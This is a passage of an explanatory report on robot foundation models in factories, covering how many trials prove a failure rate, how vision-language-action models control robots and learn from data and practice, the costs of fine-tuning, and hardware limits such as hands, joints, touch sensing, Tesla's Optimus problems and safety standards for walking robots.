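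Drone operators face the same problem. *FleetScape* (2026) estimated about ten drones per pilot by dividing the average time between a drone's requests by the time a pilot needs to deal with one, including about five seconds to understand the situation. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) points out that one well-known method for sharing a supervisor among robots leaves out this delay, because it assumes the supervisor can switch between them instantly. It also cites evidence that people who supervise more robots have a heavier workload and can lose track of what each one is doing.

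None of these estimates hold when robots fail together. If sunlight through a skylight dazzles every camera in the building, 20 robots may call for help in the same minute. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studied this problem for fleets of driverless taxis and set the number of remote operators so that demand would exceed it only 0.1% of the time. For the same assurance, a factory would need many more supervisors than its average workload requires. Otherwise, it would have to accept that everything occasionally stops.

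### How many trials it takes to prove a failure rate

A buyer who needs fewer than one failure in 1,000 can't learn much from 50 clean trials. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 33 hours of work at 40 seconds a part. Showing that a robot meets the 1-in-108 limit takes only 324 parts, or less than four hours. Showing Wise's 99.99%, which came to one failure in 30,000 parts, would take 90,000 parts and 1,000 hours.

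A robot has to be much better than the standard to pass reliably. One that fails once in 3,000 attempts on average, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the buyer needs about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

Most research papers report far fewer trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower limit at 83% for 20 successes in 20 trials. Comparing two robots also takes many trials, with about 356 of each needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task. Researchers can reduce the number of trials by scoring how far the robot got. *Learning Dexterous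 Manipulation* (2026) reports a case in which establishing a difference took 18 trials with graded scores, compared with 80 pass-or-fail trials. Graded scores help a laboratory choose between two policies, but a factory still needs pass-or-fail trials to measure how often a robot fails.

The 3/n rule has conditions that are well known to medical researchers, who use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. Robot failures can go unnoticed too, for example when a camera that checks whether a part is in place misses a scratch on it. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real job. If a robot with a new gripper handles 3,000 parts from one delivery on one cloudy weekend, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle the next delivery, or how the same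 gripper will perform after a year's wear. And if the claim is that the robot can handle objects it has never seen, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the relevant sample size is the number of objects. For that claim, a robot that picks up ten unfamiliar mugs 300 times each has a sample of ten, even though it has completed 3,000 trials.

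## How robot foundation models control a robot and learn a new job

How reliably a robot picks up unfamiliar mugs depends on its policy and the examples its developers trained it on. In most robot foundation models, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which controls the robot in rounds of about half a second.

### One round of the control loop

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is typical of the design. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each round has five steps:

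1. The robot sends the model images from up to four cameras, the positions of its joints and a text instruction such as "peel vegetables".
2. A vision-language model, which its developers first trained on images and text, converts all this into an internal description of the scene and the task. In π0.7 this part is Google's open model Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses that description to produce a chunk of 50 future motions. Each motion is a set of target positions for the joints and grippers. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, the chunk covers one second.
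4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 motions, while a simple conventional controller drives the motors towards each target.
5. The cameras take new images and the next round begins.

A large model can control a fast robot by producing motions in chunks, because it then doesn't have to run 50 times a second. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures of 1 to 5 billion parameters and 10 to 50 motions per chunk. π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, runs about twice a second and takes at most a tenth of a second each time.

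### How the action expert turns noise into motion

Suppose half the people who recorded examples moved a cup to the left of a vase and the other half moved it to the right. A network trained to predict the average motion would steer the cup into the vase. Most recent VLAs avoid this with flow matching, in which the action expert turns random numbers into one definite motion in a few steps.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, set out the training objective for LingBot-VLA, a model from the Chinese company Robbyant. Training takes a recorded chunk of motions A, a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and a random mixing value s between 0 and 1. It then blends the two:

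A_s = s × A + (1 − s) × ε

The network v receives the blend, the value of s and the observation O, which includes the images, the instruction and the robot's position. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖v(A_s, O, s) − (A − ε)‖²

The term A − ε is the direction from the random numbers straight to the recorded motion, so the network learns which way to move from any blend. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise and takes N small steps:

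chunk ← chunk + v(chunk, O, s) ÷ N

Suppose one number should be 4 centimetres and its random starting value is −1. The direction is 5, so each of five steps adds 1, and the value goes from −1 to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Engineers call these steps denoising. A chunk for two six-joint arms with grippers contains 700 such numbers, and the network adjusts them all together. In the vase example, some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one. π0.7 uses five denoising steps. Adamopoulos and colleagues say five to ten is usual, with each step taking one or two milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor (GPU).

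Some earlier models output numbers one at a time, as a chatbot outputs words. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, does this after rounding each number to one of 256 levels. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026) notes that a revised version, which outputs a whole chunk at once, was up to 26 times faster.

### Removing the pauses

If a robot moves for half a second and then waits a tenth of a second for its next chunk of actions, it stands still for a sixth of the time. On a part that takes 40 seconds, it waits for almost seven seconds.

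Asynchronous inference removes the wait by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. But by the time the new chunk is ready, the robot has moved from the position shown in the images, and an abrupt switch could make the arm jerk. Physical Intelligence therefore gives the model the motions the robot is already committed to, so the new chunk continues from them. In training, the company simulates delays of up to 12 motions, or 240 milliseconds at 50 commands a second.

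The robot still reacts late. With 0.1 seconds of computing and 0.5 seconds between chunks, it may be acting on images 0.6 seconds old. A parcel on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 6 centimetres in that time, so the policy has to predict where the parcel will be.

Reaction time also depends on where the computer is. Adamopoulos and colleagues found that a small computer on the robot can take three times as long as a server in the same building, and they cite evidence that an onboard computer can shorten battery life by up to 45%. Their system ran eight different models on a server with four GPUs and served up to 64 robots, delivering at least 98% of chunks on time. Sharing a GPU among 16 robots would make computing cheap, but a robot that requests two chunks a second would still get a late one about every 25 seconds. When that happens, the robot can keep moving for another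 half second using the unused half of the previous chunk.

### Memory, touch and foresight

The basic VLA acts only on the latest images. If a robot has put a screw into a box and closed the lid, the next image doesn't show that the screw is inside. π0.7 also receives up to six earlier frames, one second apart, which is enough to recall a recent motion but not the first half of a long job. A separate high-level model keeps a record of past instructions and chooses the next one, such as "open the fridge door". *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) describes a similar division of work at Google DeepMind, where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 plans tasks and checks progress, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 turns instructions into motor commands.

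Many VLAs receive no touch data. π0.7 works from images and joint positions, so it can detect a slipping part only if a camera shows the slip. The American humanoid maker Figure added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, and its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a policy that takes in all of these readings.

The basic design also lacks foresight. It produces motions like those that followed similar images in training, without comparing what different motions would lead to. Some developers therefore add a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Amer, Bankovic and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, describe how the German warehouse-robot company Sereact uses one to plan. The world model generates several possible futures, and a second network scores each of them:

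score = progress − λ × risk + β × chance of completion

Progress is how much closer the predicted future brings the robot to finishing the task, risk is the estimated probability of a failure along the way, and λ and β set the weight of each term. Sereact trained the scoring network on records of real warehouse work with known outcomes. The action expert then produces motions that follow the best-scoring future.

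Sereact fine-tuned Cortex 2.0 and π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, on the test tasks with the same amount of computing, then compared them. Cortex 2.0's planner evaluated two possible futures at a time.

| Task | Runs | Success, Cortex 2.0 | Success, π0.5 | Interventions, Cortex 2.0 | Interventions, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an item between bins | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 | 2 |
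| Sorting items from trash | 10 | 95% | 61% | 0 | 53 |
| Sorting screws | 10 | 98% | 40% | 0 | 24 |
| Unpacking a shoebox | 10 | 96% | 60% | 0 | 5 |

The first row includes partial credit for unfinished attempts, and the two sorting rows count individual objects. A shoebox success rate of 96% can't come from ten pass-or-fail runs, so that row must reflect more runs or partial credit. Ten runs without an intervention are too few to show that a robot rarely needs help.

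The world model probably accounts for only part of the gap, because Sereact had already trained Cortex 2.0 on more than 25,000 hours of recordings from its own warehouse robots, and π0.5 had no access to that data. A test of Cortex 2.0 against itself is more informative about the world model's effect. Cortex 2.0 succeeded 96.2% of the time when it predicted one future, and so had none to choose between, and 99.6% of the time when it predicted 30. That cut failures from about one in 26 to one in 250, but it raised the time per step from 0.31 seconds to 9.2 seconds.

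Such slow planning can still save money if a robot uses it sparingly. For the example robot that costs $10.42 an hour, the nine extra seconds for one long planning step cost about 2.6 cents. If each failure costs $1, the drop in the failure rate saves 3.4 cents a part. One long planning step per part would therefore pay for itself if it were enough to get the whole benefit, but two would not. If each failure ruins a $20 product, the robot could take more than 20 such steps per part and still save money.

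*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of adding a world model to the same VLA. On a standard set of simulated tasks, success rose from 96.7% to between 97.6% and 98.6%. On a harder set with changed cameras, lighting and layouts, it rose from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%. These gains are much smaller than Sereact's lead over π0.5, although the best design on the standard tasks still eliminated more than half of the remaining failures. That design uses prediction only during training and discards the predictor afterwards, so it doesn't slow the robot. Robbyant also uses prediction in training, and *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes how its LingBot-VLA 2.0 learned to predict future images and depths as well as motions.

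### Where the training data comes from

Teleoperation gives the most direct training data, because it records both what the robot's cameras saw and the commands that moved its arms. LingBot-VLA used about 20,000 hours of it from nine kinds of two-armed robot, and LingBot-VLA 2.0 used 50,000 hours from 20 robot configurations. If an operator costs $30 an hour and the robot $10, 20,000 hours would cost about $800,000, not counting labelling, checking or discarded recordings.

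Jayaraj cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners that the world has about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data, compared with roughly a billion hours of internet video. At $40 an hour, recording those 300,000 hours again would cost $12 million. Even if the cost were several times higher, it would be small beside the nearly $14 billion that investors put into robotics companies in 2025. Money for operators is therefore unlikely to be the main limit. Recording enough different objects, rooms and mistakes is harder than paying for the operators' time.

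Physical Intelligence measured the value of variety by leaving out parts of π0.5's training data. In situations outside that data, the full model followed 94% of instructions, while a version trained without recordings from fixed robots in many other homes followed 33%. Removing those recordings also made the dataset smaller, but the company later separated the effects of variety and size by training π0.7 without either a random 20% of the robot data or the 20% with the most varied tasks. Removing the most varied data hurt performance on unfamiliar short tasks far more than removing random data did.

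Robots produce data as they work. Sereact has 25,000 hours of warehouse recordings and only 400 hours of teleoperation, but the recordings mostly cover jobs that its robots can already do.

Video of people is easier to collect, since it needs no robot. Figure gathers it through a smartphone app and wearable cameras for a dataset called Index. Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* gives the company's figures of more than 86,000 active participants a week and 35 minutes of new video every second. At that rate, Figure collects about 50,000 hours a day, as much as all the robot data used to train LingBot-VLA 2.0. However, a video doesn't record joint commands or how hard the person gripped, and human hands differ from robot hands. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an earlier project that taught a humanoid to walk to places in a home using only human video. For handling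 objects, Figure still fine-tunes its models on examples of each task.

Simulation works best for balance and walking. Figure trained the part of Helix 02 that controls the humanoid's whole body in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varying the physical conditions at random so the skill would carry over to real robots. For Cortex 2.0, which handles objects, Sereact used more than 10 million real recordings and only about 20,000 simulated ones.

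Bad recordings can be useful if developers label them. Physical Intelligence labels π0.7's training examples with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. In a T-shirt folding test, adding slower and sloppier demonstrations could make a model trained without these labels worse, while a model trained with them kept improving.

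### What more data buys

Wu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA on increasing amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Its success rate on real robots rose with more data and showed no sign of levelling off, but it remained low. After fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task, the full model averaged about 17% across 100 varied tasks on four kinds of robot. Under the same conditions, π0.5 averaged 13%.

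Figure has measured a more exact relationship for human video. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, with the largest part eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's motions by a predictable amount. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest run before training it, and the forecast was off by only 0.54% of the total change in error across the range.

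A company planning a large training run can use a scaling law of this kind to estimate how more video will change its model's prediction error, but not how many parts the robot will drop in a factory. Hochedel and Lalonde, who adapted OpenVLA to an industrial arm, repeatedly found that models that looked promising on recorded data behaved unstably on the real robot. A small error in one motion puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, and the model has to make its next prediction from there. Figure also kept the size of its model fixed, so its result doesn't show whether larger models would do better.

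### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy that only copies people cannot be better than its demonstrations, and people often work slowly when they teleoperate a robot. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve on the demonstrations by practising. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence did this with a large VLA.

The robot first learns the task from demonstrations and then attempts it many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the images how many time steps remain until the task is done, and gives a very low value to situations that lead to failure. The system then judges each motion by its advantage:

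advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

The robot loses one point at every time step, so the value is minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose the value function estimates that 100 steps remain, and 20 steps later it estimates 70. The advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10, which means the robot is 10 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the second estimate had been 90, the advantage would be −10.

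The team sets a threshold for each task, labels every motion above it "Advantage: positive" and every other motion "Advantage: negative", and trains the VLA on all of them. Human corrections always count as positive. Failed attempts help teach the model what the negative label means. When the robot is working, its instruction includes the positive label, which steers it towards motions like the better ones.

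On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut the failure rate by at least half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without an interruption. If a robot's yearly cost stays the same, doubling its successes per hour halves the cost of each success. Reliability still needs to improve. A robot that fails once in ten attempts would have to halve its failure rate about four times to reach the one failure in 108 attempts allowed in the 40-second example.

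Practice on one task can also improve a general model. Physical Intelligence added the recordings of these practice runs to π0.7's training data, and the single model matched the separately trained specialist models on all their tasks. It folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did. Versions of π0.7 trained without the robots' own attempts did significantly worse.

### How far skills transfer

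Much of the evidence for foundation models comes from jobs that developers already have examples of. The Toyota Research Institute, for instance, fine-tuned its general models on the tasks in its comparison, so the results don't show whether a robot can do a job nobody has demonstrated.

Physical Intelligence tested a harder kind of transfer with shirts. It had recorded folding almost entirely on small, light arms and had no laundry data from a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms with an 80% success rate. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. People using the small arms had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e arms π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

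π0.7's training data included other tasks on these arms, so only doing laundry with them was new, and the human operators would presumably have improved with practice. But the result matters for cost because, if skills carry over from light arms to heavy ones, companies can record demonstrations on cheap robots that are easy to steer and use the learned skills on industrial machines.

The company also tested π0.7 on loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. The robot failed when given a single instruction but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence then trained the high-level model on those spoken instructions, without having to teleoperate the robot. On a set of such tasks, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach.

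The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the air fryer task was. The training data contained two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and a public dataset showed another robot arm opening one and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. Physical Intelligence considers those recordings quite different from its test, but accepts that nobody can be certain what is new to a model with so much training data. Whether the robot recombined skills or recalled a similar case makes no difference to a factory that wants only this job done, but it matters a great deal for the next job, which may have no close match in the data. Across the company's tests, the success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot.

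In September 2026 Figure tested whether its humanoid, running the company's Helix 2.5 model, could tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. Figure had fine-tuned the model on examples of all three tasks from elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The scoring was strict. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, or bring the four corners of a towel within an inch of each other, and any safety intervention counted as a failure. The time limits were generous, at a minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

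Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An identical model with the same fine-tuning but no training on Index completed about 9%, so the difference is due to the human video in Index.

The improvement looks more modest for a single action. If the robot has to pick up 14 toys and each attempt is independent, a 9% chance of getting them all requires about 84% success per toy, and a 56% chance requires about 96%. The comparison model was also weak, since it started from random numbers. Most VLAs, including Figure's Helix 02, start from a vision-language model that already recognises many objects, and the experiment doesn't show how much human video would improve such a VLA. Figure did compare Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained and tested in the same place. Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate while working in unfamiliar homes and using half as much task data.

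### Adapting a model to one new job

Until recently, an outside company that wanted to use such a model had to run the training itself. Physical Intelligence's open models require more than 8 gigabytes of GPU memory to run, 22.5 to fine-tune a small set of added parameters and 70 to fine-tune the whole model, according to Jayaraj. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models as an online service, which it describes in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The customer uploads demonstrations, starts the fine-tuning on Physical Intelligence's computers, and then runs the robot over the internet. After watching where the robot fails, the customer records more demonstrations of those situations and trains the model again.

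After four days of such rounds, one early user, the San Francisco company Almond, had its two-armed robot removing rough edges from spacers, which are parts of the robot itself. A video of the robot at work doesn't show how often it fails. Some early users had trouble with their network connections. If a robot normally uses half of each one-second chunk of motions before the next arrives, it runs out of motions when a chunk is more than half a second late.

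Sereact's tests indicate roughly how much data a job needs. The company recorded half an hour of demonstrations for moving items between bins, about eight hours each for screws and shoeboxes, and 21 hours for sorting items from trash. At $30 an hour, eight hours cost about $250. Fine-tuning took 200 GPU-hours, or $600 at an assumed $3 an hour. The total of about $850 is well below the $2,200 that the faster robot in the earlier example saves over a run of 38,000 parts.

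If one engineer at $75 an hour also spends four eight-hour days on the job, the total rises to about $3,250. The run would then have to reach about 57,000 parts before the robot saved any money, even if it needed no new fixtures. A factory with many short runs therefore needs a routine that its own operators can carry out in hours.

Hochedel and Lalonde's difficulties show why engineers are still necessary. The problems came less from the model than from mismatches in the setup around it. The model and the robot can measure positions from different reference points, images and motions can be slightly out of sync, and software can crop pictures differently in training and in use. A person watching a recording may not notice these mismatches, but any one of them can send the arm to the wrong place.

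The work also continues after the robot passes its first test. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, describes cameras that shift, grippers that wear and fixtures that move as a customer changes its process. The model may still produce the same motions as on the first day, but the task no longer matches its training examples, and someone has to find out what changed before recording new ones.

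## Hands, joints, sensors and safety

A policy can correct for a shifted camera or a worn gripper only if the robot can detect the error and move finely enough to fix it. The body has to provide this sensing and precision, along with enough strength, for thousands of hours. Makers of cheap bodies usually save money on gears, force sensors and durability.

### Suction cups, two-finger grippers and jointed hands

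A suction cup holds an object because the air outside presses harder than the air left inside:

holding force = pressure difference × area of the cup

A suction cup 5 centimetres across with 60% of its air removed pulls with about 120 newtons, which in theory can lift 12 kilograms. Engineers allow a wide margin because cardboard leaks air and a swinging load can peel the cup off. Cups are cheap to replace, but they need a surface they can seal against, and they can't turn a key. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* how packaging and suction cups developed together, so that soft parcels are now easier to grab with suction than any other way.

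A gripper with two parallel fingers needs only one motor or air cylinder. It has been the most common robot hand since the 1960s, and Brooks counts more than 1,000 varieties from the German maker Schunk alone. A factory can fit fingertips shaped for one part and replace the pads when they wear. But the gripper can't roll an object between its fingers, as a person does with a pen. To change its grip, the robot has to put the object down and pick it up again, or push it against something, which lengthens the cycle.

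A hand with many joints could turn the object and use tools made for people. However, Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Part of the problem is the number of things that can break. If joints fail at random and one failure stops the hand:

time between hand failures = time between failures of one joint ÷ number of joints

If each joint lasts 20,000 hours on average, a one-motor gripper runs for eight years of single shifts. A hand with 20 such joints runs for an average of 1,000 hours, or less than five months, before one fails. In the 40-second example, replacing a $5,000 hand that often would add 6.5 cents to each part, half the worker's cost per part.

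### Inside a robot joint

Electric motors work best at thousands of turns a minute, where they produce little torque, or turning force. An arm needs the opposite. Holding the median cobot's load of 5.5 kilograms at its full reach of 91 centimetres takes about 49 newton-metres at the shoulder, before counting the arm's own weight. A reducer, a set of gears between the motor and the arm, trades speed for torque:

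joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

A motor that produces 1 newton-metre at 3,000 turns a minute, driving a joint through a gearbox with a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 80%, gives the joint 80 newton-metres at 30 turns a minute.

Many precise arms use a strain wave reducer. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup, pressing teeth on the outside of the cup into those of a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. Many teeth mesh at once, so the joint has almost no play, the small free movement when the load changes direction. Planetary reducers, in which several gears circle a central one, usually cost less and survive knocks better but have more play.

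Small amounts of play in a joint become large errors at the end of the arm. At 91 centimetres from the joint, play of a sixtieth of a degree moves the gripper by 0.26 millimetres, five times the median cobot's positioning accuracy. Half a degree moves it by 8 millimetres. An encoder on the motor side of the gears can't detect this play, so better joints have a second encoder on the arm side. A wrist camera also helps, because the policy can keep adjusting the arm until the gripper lines up with the part. But when a plug touches its socket, the load on the joint can reverse, and the joint can suddenly shift by the full amount of play.

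Friction in the gears makes force harder to control. A robot can estimate how hard it is pushing from its motor current, without an extra sensor, but small forces can go undetected because of the friction. Friction of 5 newton-metres at the shoulder can mask up to 5.5 newtons at full reach, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. A torque sensor avoids most of this error by measuring how far a piece of metal twists on the arm side of the gears.

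Heat limits how long a joint can exert force. Doubling a motor's torque takes roughly twice the current and produces four times the heat, even if the robot is only holding a box still. A small motor in a finger may therefore pinch hard for a second but not for a whole shift. Heat also lengthens the arm, which matters for a tight fit. A 91-centimetre length of aluminium grows by about 0.2 millimetres when it warms by 10°C.

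### What touch adds

A human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive nerve endings, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University that Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. But she had learned to light matches using touch, and a robot that has never had touch may learn another method.

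Touch sensing helps a robot insert parts. If a plug catches on one edge of its socket, the force on that side shows which way to tilt it, so the robot can ease off instead of pushing harder. A rise in force followed by a sudden drop can show that a latch has clicked. Touch can also show that a cable is slipping through the fingers or pulling tight enough to loosen the other end. It works behind panels too, where cameras have no view.

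Cameras can replace some of this. Holson told Scientific American that a camera close to the fingers shows how the fingers' rubber and the object deform, and the policy can infer force from that. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife pressing into the bread.

Stiff parts move less under force, which makes the force harder to detect with a camera. If an extra 20 newtons moves a plug by only 0.2 millimetres, the plug shifts by about 1.3 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide that covers 10 centimetres. Softer fingertips would make the movement easier to see, but the plug could then tilt in the grip. Touch sensors would measure the force directly, though Holson considers them more expensive and delicate than cameras.

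### Can better models make up for simple hardware?

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues that good intelligence can compensate for bad hardware. The company's arms sell for about $3,500 each, less than a tenth of the list price of ABB's GoFa.

Its best evidence comes from the Robot Olympics. Holson had expected some of the challenges, such as turning a sock inside out, to require many-fingered hands, but Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting he was wrong. The robots did them with pincers, after fine-tuning on less than nine hours of data for most of the challenges. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also reports a comparison with a model that had no general robot training. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress on them, against 72% for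 the company's own model, so the improvement came from a better model rather than better hands.

The hardware still limited some tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange until the team gave it a metal tool.

Brooks argues that this approach can't reach human dexterity. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models were all trained on data that engineers had already put into a suitable form, such as sound split into frequency bands. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Videos of hands at work don't record the forces involved, so collecting more videos won't supply that data. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Physical Intelligence sells access to its models and Brooks's company builds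 wheeled warehouse robots without human-like hands.

Recent evidence weakens the strong form of Brooks's claim. In September 2025 he cited Holson's challenges as examples of the dexterity humanoids would need, and within months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 without touch sensors. But its average success rate was 52%, far short of one failure in 108, and nobody has shown how many of the failures come from the model and how many from the hardware.

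When a robot fails at a job, teleoperation can help show whether the hardware or the policy is the problem. If a practised operator can do the job reliably through the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the policy needs work. If the operator keeps failing too, a better policy may not help much.

Much of the dispute also matters less in a factory, where a robot needs to do only one job at a time and engineers can give it a special tool, as Physical Intelligence did for the orange. Each tool adds to the integration cost, so a complex hand makes more sense the more often jobs change.

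### Tesla's trouble with Optimus's hands

The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that Tesla had increased output of its Optimus humanoid about tenfold in a few months but was struggling to build the robot's complex hands reliably. According to Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026), which summarises the report, Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by August. Their hands and forearms contain more than 100 small parts and screws that workers still fit manually. Some came out misaligned, and Tesla had to take those robots off the line and rework them. Even if workers fitted each of 100 parts correctly 99.9% of the time, about one set in ten would contain a mistake.

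The touch sensors also failed, so Tesla designed a sensing glove that it can replace without changing the whole hand. This makes repairs cheaper but doesn't make the fingers' gears and motors last longer.

The Information relied on unnamed sources, but Tesla confirmed much of the problem on its earnings call in October. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts of the hardware and was concerned about the reliability of the robot's custom gears. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as skin does. He also said Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month.

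A hand life of one month would be far too short for cheap labour. The robot in the 40-second example makes about 15,900 parts in a month of single shifts. A $5,000 hand that lasted only that long would add 31 cents to the cost of each part, more than twice the worker's cost per part. To add less than one cent, the hand would have to last for more than 500,000 parts, or about two years and seven months.

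Tesla said in October that its first production-quality robots proved that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That can be true even if the robots wear out too soon, because a factory can build a fragile design consistently. Tesla plans to lease the first robots instead of selling them so it can take them back for mechanical improvements, according to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026).

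Optimus has problems with both its hardware and its ability to learn. Better hands alone would not make it useful, since it can need several days of training to learn a fairly simple new task. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards seeing robots' minds as the main obstacle, as she thinks they were for driverless cars. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts more weight on hands and repairs, and argues that a robot isn't economical if an elbow motor wears out every week.

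### Fixed, wheeled and legged bodies

An arm bolted to the floor draws power from the wall and its base stays in a known position, but somebody has to bring it the work. Lee points out that this is often cheap, because a simpler robot can do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A wheeled base lets one robot serve several machines, which is useful if each needs a new part only every few minutes. The base rarely stops in exactly the same place twice, so the robot has to use its cameras to find the machine again.

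Legs can climb stairs and step over obstacles, but most factory floors are flat, and legs make it harder to carry a large battery. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts, an eight-hour shift takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 15 kilograms of typical lithium-ion batteries. A wheeled base carries that weight near the floor, which makes the robot steadier, while a walking robot has to hold it up with its motors.

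A smaller battery works if the robot can swap it quickly. With one kilowatt-hour, the same robot runs for about 200 minutes. Charging for an hour after each run takes 23% of its total time, while a three-minute swap like the Walker S2's takes 1.5%.

Brooks expects many robots that companies still call humanoids to have wheels instead of legs, and many to have two-finger grippers instead of hands. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, mainly for safety.

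### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

Pressing the emergency stop on an industrial arm cuts power to its motors, and brakes lock the joints. A walking robot falls over when its motors stop, while a base with four wheels stays upright.

A falling robot releases energy roughly equal to its weight times the height of its centre of mass. For a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 85 centimetres, that is about 580 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from six metres. Unitree's 29-kilogram R1 would release about 175 joules if its centre of mass is halfway up, so being safe beside a small humanoid is little evidence that a person would be safe beside a large one. The legs can also hit whatever is in the way when the motors swing them quickly to catch a stumble. Brooks advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot, which means keeping about 28 square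 metres of floor clear around it.

A robot could crouch before cutting its power, but then its balance control becomes part of the safety system and has to work even when something else has failed. A broken hip motor, for example, might both trigger the stop and prevent the crouch. Fencing the robot off avoids this problem but keeps it from working beside people, and working beside people is one of the main reasons to give it a human shape.

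Existing safety standards leave a gap here, as the British standards body BSI explained in its case for a new standard. The table shows the main standards and drafts as of June 2026.

| ISO standard | What it covers | Limit or status |
|---|---|---|
| 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Don't cover the risks of moving around |
| 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that balance actively |
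| 13482 | Service robots, such as those for personal care | Doesn't cover industrial workplaces |
| 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft under review |
| Separate standard for other industrial mobile robots | Robots that stay upright without active balancing | Working draft |

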